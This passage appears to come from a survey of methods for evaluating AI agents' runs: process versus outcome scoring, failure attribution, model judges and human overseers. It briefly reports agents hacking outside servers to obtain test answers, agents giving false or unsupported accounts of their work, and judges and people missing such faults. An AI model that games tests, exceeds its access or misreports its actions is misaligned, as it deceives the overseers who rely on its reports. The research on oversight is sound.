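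Mistakes also compound. If each step has a 95% chance of being right and any mistake ruins the run, an agent gets through 20 steps only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2026) tested an open-weight model on shopping and payment tasks. The model completed 75% of conversations with one or two turns, but only 43% of those with five or more. Compounding may not be the only cause, since long conversations may involve harder tasks and a failing agent may prolong them.

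Counting errors is a poor way to score a run because agents repair some of their mistakes. An agent that caught and fixed half of its mistakes would get through the same 20 steps about 60% of the time. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) identified 295 errors in 44 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and handles files. That is nearly seven errors per run, including some that the agents later recovered from. Automatic scoring may miss such recoveries. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) found that models reading whole debates between agents struggled to tell whether a later reply had repaired an earlier mistake.

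An agent can also get the right result by doing something forbidden. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a security incident at OpenAI in which agents hacked outside servers to get the answers to a test. An evaluator who checked only the answers would have given them full marks.

### Two hotel bookings

Suppose two versions of the hotel agent handle the same trip, and the evaluator's reference path is calendar, search, policy, compare, book. Run A skips the policy step but happens to book a hotel under the $220 cap, and the employee rates it 5. Run B searches twice but otherwise follows the reference path, and it also books a hotel under the cap. The employee likes that hotel less and rates the run 3.

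| Scoring rule | Run A | Run B | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with the reference | 0 | 0 | tie |
| Share of the required calls that the agent made | 4/5 = 0.80 | 5/5 = 1.00 | B |
| Share of the agent's calls that it needed | 4/4 = 1.00 | 5/6 = 0.83 | A |
| End state: right nights, price under the cap | pass | pass | tie |
| Policy rule: open the policy before booking | fail | pass | B |
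| Employee's rating | 5 | 3 | A |

Runs A and B each win under two rules and tie under the other two, so an evaluator who picks the rule after seeing the scores can make either version win. Averaging the two shares gives 0.90 for A and 0.92 for B, but these averages don't show that one run skipped a safeguard and the other made an extra search.

### Comparing calls with a reference

Exact matching takes little effort and suits tasks with only one acceptable procedure, such as a fixed series of safety checks. For most other tasks, it marks good runs as failures. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Answer*, point out that GTA, a benchmark for agents that use tools, provides one reference path for each request even though other paths also work. Listing every valid path would be too much work.

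Checking only for required calls allows any order and ignores extra steps, so run B loses no points for its second search. But it treats all required calls as equally important. An agent that read the calendar, searched, opened the policy and compared hotels but never booked one would score 0.80, the same as run A, even though the employee would have no hotel room.

The evaluator also has to check each call's arguments, because an agent can call the right tool and still book the wrong week. When *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) rescored the same traces by arguments instead of tool names, the share of attacks that appeared to succeed fell from 21.7% to 1.2%.

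Code can compare dates and prices, but it has trouble with search phrases because different ones, such as "hotels near the client" and the client's street address, may return the same list. In *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose*, Chong, Abichandani and colleagues (2026) write each requirement as a short plain-language note, such as "Agent should enable Wifi". The notes can cover tool calls, their order and what the agent tells the user. For each note, a model judge reads the trace several times, and the majority verdict counts. This works for many kinds of agent without access to their databases, but a trace can't prove the end state.

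### Checking the end state

τ-bench and its successor τ²-bench, which supplied the tasks for the *GAUGE* study, avoid the problem of multiple paths by checking only the final database and what the agent told the customer. Every route to the right result gets the same score.

Building such a test takes a lot of work. AppWorld, a similar benchmark, took 14 months and about 100,000 lines of code, according to Chuang and colleagues. Chuang and colleagues instead replace the database with a language model that reads the conversation and tool calls and keeps a record of what the database would contain. The model changes this record only if a tool's reply shows that an action, such as adding money to an account, succeeded. A judge then compares the final record with the expected one. Its verdicts matched human experts' more than 90% of the time.

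In that system, language models also simulate the tools, so there is no real database to check the record against. The method is therefore most useful for testing an agent before engineers have built its tools. Once the hotel agent can make real bookings, looking up the reservation is simpler and more reliable.

End-state scoring can't distinguish run A from run B. It also gives every failure a zero, whether the agent got stuck on the calendar or completed everything except the payment. For tasks with hundreds of steps, it may discard most of the information about an agent's ability.

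### Giving credit for partial progress

Wang and colleagues split computer tasks into subgoals to recover some of that information. Their benchmark has 305 tasks for agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard. The tasks have 2,814 subgoals in total, about nine each, and each subgoal depends on earlier ones. For every step in recorded runs, people marked which subgoal the agent was working on, whether that subgoal was possible, and whether the step advanced or completed it. This produced 67,264 labels and took more than 5,000 hours.

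The best model judge, GPT-5.6-Sol, correctly identified whether the agent had completed a subgoal in 94.1% of cases, compared with 95.6% for a second person. It did much worse at judging whether a step made progress and whether a subgoal was possible. Its F1 scores, which are out of 100 and penalise both missed cases and false ones, were 74.7 for progress and 61.9 for possibility, compared with 94.1 and 91.6 for people. These questions are less clear-cut. If an agent adds a feature to a program but also introduces a bug, a judge could reasonably say either that it made progress or that it didn't.

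The leading agent depends on how the evaluator adds up the subgoals.

| Agent | Tasks with every feasible subgoal completed | Feasible subgoals completed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 74.4% | 93.2% |

Luna fails slightly more tasks but usually gets further before failing. If all tasks had the same number of subgoals, Luna would have missed about 27% of the subgoals in the tasks it failed, and Opus about 60%. Users who need the finished document may prefer Opus, but those who can complete the last steps by hand may prefer Luna.

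Neither lead is certain. The gap in whole tasks completed is about ten out of 305, which could be chance. On subgoals, the three GPT-5.6 models took the top three places, but the judge was also a GPT-5.6 model and may have favoured them. Wang and colleagues were reassured about favouritism because the judge ranked itself below four Claude models, but that ranking was based on whole tasks rather than subgoals.

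Partial credit also raises the question of whether early progress should count for more. Chong and colleagues offer two measures. Progress per turn ignores when progress happens, while the area under a graph of progress rewards making it early. Suppose booking a flight meets one requirement, booking a hotel meets three, and each takes the agent one turn. Progress per turn is 0.5 in either order, because the agent meets all four requirements in two turns. The area is 1.25 if it books the hotel first, but only 0.75 if it books the flight first. Rewarding early progress makes sense for a web search, where a good early result narrows the rest of the work, but here it would penalise the agent for the harmless choice of booking the flight first.

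### Writing a rubric for each task

Subgoals show what an agent finished, but not how well it did the work. A model judge can grade quality with a rubric, but a general rubric covering helpfulness and fluency would miss what matters in a booking. *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026) has a language model write a rubric from the task description, usually with five criteria, a weight for each and a description of every score from 1 to 5. For the hotel task, the criteria might include correct dates and following the policy. The judge then scores each step on each criterion and records how relevant the step was to that criterion.

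Ding compared the scores with those of three human annotators on three benchmarks. The correlations were 0.79, 0.74 and 0.77, compared with 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62 for GPT-4 without a rubric. On the first benchmark, which covers web tasks, a generic rubric reached 0.51 and a template for the subject area reached 0.65. Half of the gain over the generic rubric therefore came from the template, which a team could write once by hand.

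A weighted average can hide a serious failure, because high scores on some criteria can make up for a low score on another. In Ding's example, a run that scores 5 for searching, 5 for extracting information and 1 for reasoning averages 3.8, above the pass mark of 3.5. Ding therefore also sets a minimum score for each criterion.

Automatically written rubrics, like any rubric written in advance, can miss criteria that matter to the user. Shankar and colleagues found that people discover some of their criteria only while grading. A model that has read only "quiet, near the client, not too expensive" has no basis for including that this employee hates crossing motorways.

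### Scoring without a reference path

Kim and colleagues use neither a reference path nor a rubric for each task. Their method, TRACE, stores every tool call with its input and result in what they call an evidence bank. A model judge uses the bank to score three things:

- Efficiency is the share of the collected evidence that the agent needed for its answer.
- Hallucination is the share of steps in which the agent's written reasoning has no support in the evidence collected so far.
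- Adaptivity is whether the agent tries a sensible alternative after a tool fails.

TRACE was tested on good runs with known flaws added. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the evidence bank raised accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps from 81% to 94%. It made little difference to the other two scores, which were already above 94%. On a second dataset, it raised GPT-4.1's accuracy at spotting unnecessary steps by less than two points and slightly lowered Claude Sonnet 4's. Added flaws may also be easier to find than natural ones.

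TRACE can assess only the evidence that an agent collected. Run A gets a perfect efficiency score partly because it never opened the policy. Run B loses points for its second search even if the agent was sensibly checking that the price hadn't changed. Rewarding efficiency alone would encourage agents to skip checks.

### Finding the step that caused a failure

A developer can see from a low score that something went wrong, but not what to fix. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) define a decisive error as a mistake whose correction would turn the failure into a success. If a run has several, they blame the earliest. Three experts spent 84 hours applying this definition to 184 failed runs by teams of agents to create the Who&When dataset. The best automatic method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%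 of the time.

The definition assumes that after the correction, the agents also adjust their later actions "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this makes even a harmless early slip decisive, because the run would succeed if every later action were correct. Barke and colleagues found a run in which the agents recovered from the error labeled decisive in Who&When, then failed because of a later one. They instead look for the first error from which the agent never recovers.

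Their tool, also called AgentRx, turns tool descriptions, policies and earlier results into checks. Each check has a condition under which it applies and a test that the step must pass. For example, if a shop agent tells a customer that 11 T-shirt options are available, the tool counts the options in the product data. A model judge then reads the run and a list of failed checks and chooses the step to blame.

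AgentRx found the exact step in 42.7% of failed τ-bench runs, about 36% of Magentic-One runs and 82.5% of runs by Flash, which diagnoses faults in cloud services. The Flash figure is weak evidence that the checks help, because those runs had a median of three steps and a judge without the checks scored 80.2%. The checks helped most on τ-bench, where the judge alone scored 29.9%.

*Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (Phan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents LiteTrajEval, which aims to lower costs by using fixed rules to mark suspicious steps and shorten the trace, then calling a model judge once. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes MAST, a collection of more than 1,600 traces that sorts failures into 14 types across three groups: poor system design, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. Sorting failures this way can show a team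 that its agents often fail to check their work, but it doesn't identify the step to fix in a particular run.

With the same model as judge, LiteTrajEval cost about a sixth as much as AgentRx. In Magentic-One runs, it flagged a step within three steps of 83% of the errors that people had marked, compared with 45% for AgentRx. In τ-bench's retail runs, the figures were 82% and 59%. But LiteTrajEval can list several suspect steps, while AgentRx is designed to choose one. The 43 Magentic-One runs in which AgentRx reported a problem contained 77 marked groups of errors, so one guess per run would usually miss many of them. Phan and colleagues also tested only failed runs, so we don't know how often LiteTrajEval would blame a step in a good run.

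Accuracy at finding the faulty step has improved considerably since 2025. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then traces each suspected error back to its source and forward to its effects. In one run, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, overlooked *Demon Slayer* in it at step 16, and gave the wrong count at step 19. DeFA correctly identified step 16 as the source of the error. The table shows how often three methods, all using the model GLM-5.2, found the exact step.

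| Method | Who&When | Who&When Pro |
|---|---|---|
| One reading of the whole run | 17.9% | 69.7% |
| AgentRx | 38.6% | 68.0% |
| DeFA | 52.7% | 80.3% |

Who&When Pro is easier, probably because of how its creators made it. According to *ReCast* (2026), they inserted an error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed. This gives stronger evidence of the failure's cause than an expert's opinion does, but inserted errors can leave clues.

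Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined the two text-based systems in Who&When Pro that record agents' reasoning. A simple classifier that read the words of each step in isolation found 95% of the errors in one system and all of them in the other. In the second system, the recorded reasoning also stopped right after the inserted error. Judges trained on that data scored almost 100%, but their scores fell by 31 to 99 percentage points when Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning to the later steps.

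Judges without such training lost at most nine points, so the missing reasoning probably doesn't explain DeFA's score. Even so, accuracy on inserted errors may not carry over to natural ones. In another dataset, Xu and Gao's word classifier found 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48% of inserted errors and 55% of natural ones. Results also vary widely between datasets. On AgentErrata, *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) reports 28–31% for its own method and 2–4% for a plain judge.

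### Why several steps can share the blame

Suppose the hotel agent reads the calendar correctly, searches for the wrong week, books a room for that week and doesn't notice the wrong dates in the confirmation. The search was the first mistake, but the agent could have prevented the bad booking by checking the dates before it paid, or perhaps cancelled it after reading the confirmation. A developer might reasonably fix the search or add a date check before payment, which would catch wrong dates from any source.

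Experts often disagree in this way. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts independently mark every step that contributed to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, only 16.2% were marked by all three, and 56.1% were marked by just one. Some of the disagreement came from different ideas of a good strategy. One expert might expect an agent to search the web first, while another might accept starting with code.

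The experts could mark any number of steps, so some may have been stricter than others. But the Who&When experts, who had to choose one step, were also unsure about 15–30% of their choices before discussing them. A single agreed label hides this uncertainty, as forced choices do in other ratings.

In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed bad at finding errors mainly because benchmarks accepted only one answer. But better methods also matter. On Who&When, DeFA was nearly three times as accurate as a single reading by the same model, scored against the same labels.

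For debugging, a ranked list of suspect steps is often more useful than a single suspect. In one study, combining models from different companies produced rankings closer to the experts' than asking one model several times did (In et al.). When the evidence can't distinguish between possible causes, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends recording the cause as unresolved. The developer could then test each suspect step by correcting only that step and rerunning the task from there.

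### When a good solution takes an unexpected path

The main objection to process scoring is that it can penalize an agent for finding a better method than the evaluator had in mind. If the reference path was written before hotels offered price alerts, an agent would lose points for using one. Outcome scoring can have the same problem, as when Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole that helped the customer. But process scoring can go wrong in more places, because the evaluator has to anticipate good choices at every step.

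Scoring the process can catch an agent that got a good outcome by luck, which outcome scoring misses. Suppose one in five hotels that suit the company's travellers costs more than the $220 cap. An agent that never opens the policy and ignores price would break the cap on about 20 of every 100 trips. Checking the end state would reveal this over 100 trips, but a test of five trips would show no violation about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The policy rule catches the problem in a single run.

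Other problems, such as passing on the employee's phone number, never appear in the end state, however many tests the evaluator runs.

These arguments support strict rules for a few steps, such as protecting private data and getting approval before paying, but not failing an agent for searching twice or opening the policy late. An evaluator can still record such details to find out why an agent is slow. For example, Wang and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 completed every subgoal in one task but at one point spent 59 steps making no progress.

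Even a strict rule should specify what information the agent needs or what it must avoid, not which tool it must call. If the company puts the $220 cap in the agent's instructions, the agent has no reason to open the policy, and a rule that requires it to do so would fail a careful run. A better rule would require the current cap to be in the agent's context before it pays. The evaluator can check the trace for the cap, which may come from the instructions, the employee or a tool.

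When a run breaks a process rule but gets a good result, a person should read the trace. Run A needs a fix because the agent could not have known the cap. If the agent instead found a good method that the rule didn't allow for, the evaluator can correct the rule and rescore earlier runs from their stored traces.

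## Do model judges do better when they can see the steps?

Few teams can read every trace, so model judges do much of the reading. Showing a judge the whole run costs more than showing it only the request and the reply, so it is worth doing only if it improves the verdicts. The *GAUGE* study couldn't settle whether it does, because its two judges differed in both their instructions and what they saw. A clearer test uses runs with known faults and changes one thing at a time.

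### A support desk with planted faults

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) built such a test around a simulated customer-support desk. The agent handles refund requests with seven tools and a written procedure. It must verify the customer, look up the order, read the refund policy and confirm eligibility. It then refunds the authorised amount or passes the case to a person, and replies to the customer. A fixed script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. To create each faulty run, a program made one change to a clean run and replayed it, so that the tools' results matched the change. The program planted six kinds of fault in 50 runs each, which made 300 faulty runs and 400 runs in total. Nobody had to label the runs, because the program recorded what it had changed.

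Four of the six faults leave the reply unchanged. For example, an agent that refunds the right amount without checking eligibility sends the customer the same message as one that checks. A judge that reads only the request and the reply therefore can't tell the faulty run from the clean one, however capable the model is, unless it can look for more evidence.

Mohammadi compared two judges that used the same model, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters. The reply-only judge decided whether the reply resolved the request. The step-checking judge read the whole run and checked each step against the procedure. The table gives each judge's recall (the share of faulty runs it flagged) and its paired discrimination, which is explained below.

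| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Reply-only judge | Step-checking judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looked up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Looked up the policy for an invented product | no | 34%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunded without checking eligibility | no | 74%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Refunded the wrong amount | no | 76%, 0.00 | 100%, 1.00 |
| Stopped before finishing | yes | 100%, 0.66 | 96%, 0.96 |
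| Added an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50%, 0.16 | 18%, 0.18 |
| All faults | | 61%, 0.16 | 86%, 0.83 |
| Clean runs wrongly flagged | | 33% | 0% |

The reply-only judge flagged runs containing one of the first four faults just as often as it flagged the same runs without the fault, so its recall of 34% to 76% on those faults doesn't show that it could detect them. It flagged 23 of the 34 clean runs that ended in a refund and 10 of the other 66. Its recall was therefore highest for the two faults that can occur only when the agent pays a refund.

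Paired discrimination removes this effect by comparing each faulty run with its own clean version:

paired discrimination = (F − C) / n

In this formula, n is the number of pairs, F is the number in which the judge flags only the faulty run, and C is the number in which it flags only the clean one. A pair counts toward neither F nor C if both runs get the same verdict, since the fault didn't change the judge's decision. The result equals the share of faulty runs flagged minus the share of clean runs flagged. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that can't detect the fault scores about 0.

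For 251 of the 300 faulty runs, the judges also scored the clean version. The reply-only judge flagged only the faulty run in 43 of these pairs and only the clean run in 2, for a net rate of (43 − 2)/251 = 0.16. The step-checking judge flagged only the faulty run in 208 pairs and never flagged only the clean one, for a net rate of 0.83. Subtracting the reply-only judge's overall false alarm rate from its overall recall would give 0.28. This is too high because the program planted many of the faults in refund cases, which this judge tended to flag with or without a fault.

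Recall can be even more misleading. A smaller model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, caught 99% of the faults when told to check each step, but only because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs, and its paired discrimination was −0.01. Recall was also unstable. When Mohammadi reran the reply-only judge two months later on a newer version of the software that runs the model, its recall on the first four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, while its paired discrimination stayed at zero.

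### Promises that the judge didn't check

The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged, but only 9 of the 50 invented promises. The program used four different promises. The judge caught the one about a voucher all eight times, but caught the other three only once in a total of 42 runs. One reply ended with "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order", although no tool result mentioned a subscription. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%. In at least 11 of its 41 misses, it mentioned the invented content and accepted it.

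The hotel agent's claim that the room is quiet is a fault of this kind. A judge could confirm the dates, the policy and the price without checking where "quiet" came from. Checking each claim separately against the tool results might help, but Mohammadi didn't test this. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried an automatic check on coding agents' self-reports, and it accepted more than half of the unsupported claims.

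### Seeing the steps or being told to check them

Mohammadi gave the same model all four combinations of evidence and instruction to separate the two causes. The table shows the model's paired discrimination on the 200 faults that don't change the reply.

| What the judge sees | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

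The instruction helped only when the judge could see the steps. Seeing the steps helped a great deal on its own, and a judge that saw every step but had to judge only the reply still flagged all 100 runs in which the agent skipped the eligibility check or refunded the wrong amount. The instruction mattered for less obvious faults. Without it, the judge flagged 32 of the 50 runs in which the agent looked up an invented product, and only 6 of the 50 in which it looked up the order twice and never read the policy.

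When the fault did change the reply, seeing the steps made no measurable difference to a judge with the step-checking instruction (0.53 with the steps and 0.49 without).

### How many flags would be right?

The step-checking judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, but 100 runs are too few to show that false alarms are rare enough for everyday use. The 95% interval for its false alarm rate is 0 to 3.6%, because a judge with a true rate of 3.6% would still raise no false alarms in 100 clean runs about 2.5% of the time (0.964¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.025).

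Suppose a company checks 1,000 runs, of which 50 are faulty. With 86% recall, the judge catches about 43 of them. If its false alarm rate is 3.6%, it also flags about 34 of the 950 sound runs, so about 55% of its flags are right, compared with 9% for the reply-only judge. The company could estimate the false alarm rate more precisely by testing the judge on more sound runs. About 740 without a false alarm would lower the upper limit on that rate to 0.5%, and even at that limit about 90% of its flags would be right.

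Planted faults also differ from an agent's own mistakes. Each one breaks a single rule at a single step, and Mohammadi's design made two-thirds of them invisible in the reply. That proportion largely determines the gap between the two judges' overall scores. When Qwen2.5 itself handled 60 requests, a rule-based checker found 13 bad runs, in all of which the agent had stopped too early. The reply-only judge flagged 11 of the 13, and the step-checking judge flagged 6. But the reply-only judge also flagged 18 of the 47 runs that the checker passed, compared with 4 for the step-checking judge. There were few runs, and the checker can't detect two of the six kinds of fault, so neither judge was clearly better.

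Both models are small enough to run on a single workstation. Stronger models may be better at checking replies, but they would still miss any fault that doesn't appear in what they read.

### How often judges agree with people

Seeing the steps helps less when the end of a run already shows whether it succeeded. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) had people label 931 runs by Android phone agents as successes or failures. With only the final screenshot, four model judges matched 80.5% to 85.5% of the labels. Using 48 screenshots from across the run raised agreement by two to seven points. Adding the agent's written reasoning raised one model's agreement by only about 1.6 points. The labels covered only whether the task succeeded, so a judge got no credit for noticing a skipped safeguard.

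Judges can also be stricter than people. In *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), three experts rated 100 runs by agents that use images and tools to complete tasks in simulated phone apps. The experts agreed well with one another (kappa of 0.78). The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw the conversation and every tool call, and matched the experts' majority verdict on 86% of runs (kappa of 0.71). It failed 12 of the 44 runs that the experts passed, and passed 2 of the 56 that they failed.

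That is a false alarm rate of 27%, compared with zero on Mohammadi's clean runs. The difference is probably because those runs all followed the same script, whereas a real agent's successful runs include detours that a judge may mistake for faults. If only 5% of runs were faulty, about one in six flags from a judge with these error rates would be correct.

Showing a judge each step separately can make it too lenient. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) compared two model judges with human ratings of 128 runs on a simulated iPhone. One judge read the whole run and agreed with the human ratings on 89% of runs (kappa of 0.77). The other looked at one screenshot at a time, with the agent's action and reasoning for that step, and agreed on 80% (kappa of 0.61). Out of 1,094 rubric items, the whole-run judge wrongly passed 79 and the screenshot judge wrongly passed 188.

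The screenshot judge passed an item if any single screenshot seemed to satisfy it. These runs averaged roughly 34 steps. If a judge has a 2% chance of wrongly passing an item on each screenshot, and these errors are independent, it has about a 50% chance of wrongly passing that item during a run of that length. It can also miss later changes. If the hotel agent selected free cancellation on one page and lost it on the next, this judge would still pass that item.

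*Counsel* also has judges assess each step separately, but they see everything that happened before it. Three data scientists checked 1,131 of the judges' criticisms, taken from 225 customer-service and coding runs. In 49% of cases, the judge found a real error and explained it correctly. In another 26%, it found a real error but explained it badly, and in the other 25% it should not have flagged the step. The strongest judge picked a real error about 88% of the time and explained it correctly about 65% of the time. The data scientists agreed well on the 15 runs that all three checked (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78).

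More reasoning reduced false alarms. As a judge, GPT-OSS-120B wrongly flagged a step in 41% of its criticisms at low reasoning effort and 16% at high. But the data scientists checked only steps that a judge had flagged, so the study doesn't measure how many errors the judges missed. They also read the judge's argument before deciding, which may have persuaded them in some cases.

### Judges that can check for themselves

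A judge that only reads a trace has to rely on it to know the end state. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested judges that can use tools to search the web, query a database or inspect a document. It contains 155 tasks and 516 runs. For tasks involving databases, files and office documents, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to recreate the end state for the judge to inspect.

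The table shows F1 scores for the same model with and without tools.

| Judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 59.0 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5 | 77.3 |

Both models gained about 13 points. The gain was largest for PowerPoint tasks (31 and 25 points), probably because a list of clicks reveals little about the finished slides. It was smallest for Postgres databases (2 and 6 points), where the trace may already show most of what changed. More rounds of tool use raised the judge's scores in the areas tested, but more reasoning didn't reliably do so, which suggests that the judges mainly lacked evidence.

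The choice of model still matters. Gemini 3 Pro scored 75.1 without tools, higher than GPT-5-mini's score with them. Some of the scores without tools were also very poor. For comparison, if half of the runs succeeded, a judge that passed every run without reading it would have an F1 of 67.

For the hotel booking, a judge could open the reservation system and confirm the dates and cancellation terms. It should have read-only access so that it can't change the booking.

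### Biases in judging whole runs

A judge may prefer a longer run because it looks more thorough. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) proposes a test in which the evaluator adds redundant steps to a copy of a good run and counts how often the judge prefers the padded copy. KC hasn't reported results for agents' runs. In a small test on ordinary text, a 7-billion-parameter model preferred padded answers 7.5% of the time in English and 25% in Hindi. That test used only ten original answers per language, so it is weak evidence of how larger models would treat padded runs.

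Long runs are also harder to judge. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Agents via Planning*, asked judges to choose the better of two runs for the same request. All three types of judge became much less accurate as the runs got longer. An evaluator who checks a judge only on short hotel bookings may therefore overestimate how accurately it would judge a run that plans a ten-city trip.

Evidence is mixed on whether judges favour agents built on models from the same company. In *GAUGE*, Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents relative to GPT-5.5. *Counsel* found no significant favouritism, and Ma and colleagues found no sign that their Claude judge favoured Claude agents. In Jang and colleagues' tests, a Gemini judge passed GPT agents slightly more often than the GPT judge did.

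A larger model isn't always a better judge either. In *iOSWorld*, GPT-5.4 Mini's kappa with the human raters was 0.77, but the full GPT-5.4's was only 0.51. The larger model passed 20% of the runs, while people passed 35%. Comparing pass rates is a quick check for strictness, but it doesn't show whether the judge and the human raters passed the same runs.

### When nobody can plant a fault

Most of these tests use checkable requirements, and Shi and colleagues removed office tasks with subjective elements. When a requirement is "near" or "not too expensive", testers can't plant an objective fault, because a change that makes the booking worse for one employee may make it better for another.

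Even a judge that sees every step may lack the evidence to assess matters of taste. Suppose a light sleeper and a heavy sleeper get identical rooms, and only the heavy sleeper sleeps well. If the traces don't show how the two people differ, the judge has no basis for giving them different verdicts, and its paired discrimination between the good stay and the bad one is zero. To do better, it would need information about each person, such as earlier ratings or a stated dislike of street noise.

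Judges also tend to agree less with people on criteria that leave room for interpretation. Jang and colleagues' judge agreed with people on all 27 rubric items about tapping or selecting something, but disagreed on about 15% of items about reporting an answer. The difference isn't always large, since the judge also disagreed on 11.5% of items about opening an app.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) tested agents that explain how parts of a neural network work. Model judges agreed well with people about the finished explanations (kappas of 0.75 and 0.86). According to the paper, the judges are less reliable at scoring whether an agent had a sound plan to test its explanation. People also agreed less with one another on this question, so some of a judge's apparent errors on such criteria may be reasonable differences of opinion.

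An evaluator can still test the factual part of a subjective judgment. For example, they could edit the hotel page in a stored trace to mention a nightclub next door, then see whether the judge now flags the word "quiet".

To test whether the judge can predict an employee's taste, evaluators could show the employee pairs of bookings that differ only in price and the length of the walk, and ask which one the employee prefers in each pair. They could then give the judge that employee's earlier choices and count how often it picks the same booking as the employee. This takes many comparisons, because a judge that guessed at random would match at least 30 of 50 choices about one time in ten.

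## Do people judge an agent better when they can see its steps?

Model judges caught far more planted faults when they could read the whole run. People might gain less, because they may skim a long trace, skip to the end or trust the agent's account of what happened.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies with Magentic-UI, a Microsoft agent that operates a web browser and displays its plan, each action and regular summaries next to screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company who had some experience with AI agents.

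In the first study, participants gave Magentic-UI three tasks at once and could step in at any time. Among attempts that finished, the final result was wrong in 1 of 9 for adding a pizza to a cart, 5 of 10 for collecting tuna recipes, and 10 of 12 for working out the savings from aquarium passes. In the failed pizza order, the log listed three added items and the participant believed it, but the cart contained only two.

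Nine of the 12 participants found the text, screenshots or plans too long, repetitive or hard to follow. Several looked mainly at the final answer, or checked further only when something in it seemed wrong. Checking this way can't catch a mistake that leaves the answer looking normal. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich cite interviews with 17 developers who similarly oversaw agents through spot checks and rules of thumb.

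### The price of an aquarium pass

For the aquarium task, the agent had to work out how much a family of two adults and two children, aged five and two, would save by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets for four visits. The Seattle Aquarium's ticket prices vary by day and Washington residents have their own prices, but the request didn't mention the days of the visits or where the family lived.

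In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none got to the right answer. Three participants saw that prices varied by day, and they differed on whether to use the average price, the highest price, or only weekend prices. Only two noticed that the agent had assumed the family lived outside Washington. The agent had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

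For the Seattle Children's Museum, the agent consistently made the opposite assumption. The museum lists all its prices on one page, while the aquarium's website has a box that residents must tick. A list of the agent's actions is a poor way to reveal the aquarium assumption, because the agent made it by leaving the box unticked.

Participants also changed what they wanted during the tasks. Five added items to their food order after seeing the menu. Another had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of the six, and decided that this was "probably good enough". Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues adjusted their scoring when participants changed a request. Scoring only against the original wording would have marked some runs wrong even though their users were happy with them.

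### Why a reasonable process persuaded people

The second study tested three shorter displays of finished runs. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary explained the answer and linked phrases to screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants decided whether the answer was right and could still open the full trace.

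| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
| Cited summary | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

Six participants who accepted a wrong answer said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did." People can judge a plan by asking how they would do the task themselves, but they have to look at the details to judge how well the agent carried it out. A flowchart makes the plan easy to see but hides most of those details. For the hotel agent, "read calendar, search, check policy, compare, book" looks just as sensible when the agent has searched for the wrong week.

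Supporting evidence could also be falsely reassuring. Some participants accepted a wrong answer because the display showed evidence for every criterion they could think of, and some didn't open all the screenshots. But seeing the process helped when the agent had left out a step. One participant noticed that the agent had skipped a required check of whether the people recommending a hike had children.

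The differences between the displays are uncertain. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 correct judgments out of 23. Each display had its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so the specification may have had easier tasks. Participants also opened the full trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the summary, so the extra checking may have helped. Eight of the 12 participants had already used Magentic-UI in the first study.

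### More confidence in missed errors

The comparison in the third study was fairer. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with Magentic-UI's usual display and four with a new one, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks. Half the answers were wrong. The new display kept the full trace and added a list of requirements and assumptions, each linked to the relevant text and screenshots. Symbols marked requirements as completed (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross).

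The table gives effect sizes as Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two averages divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples.

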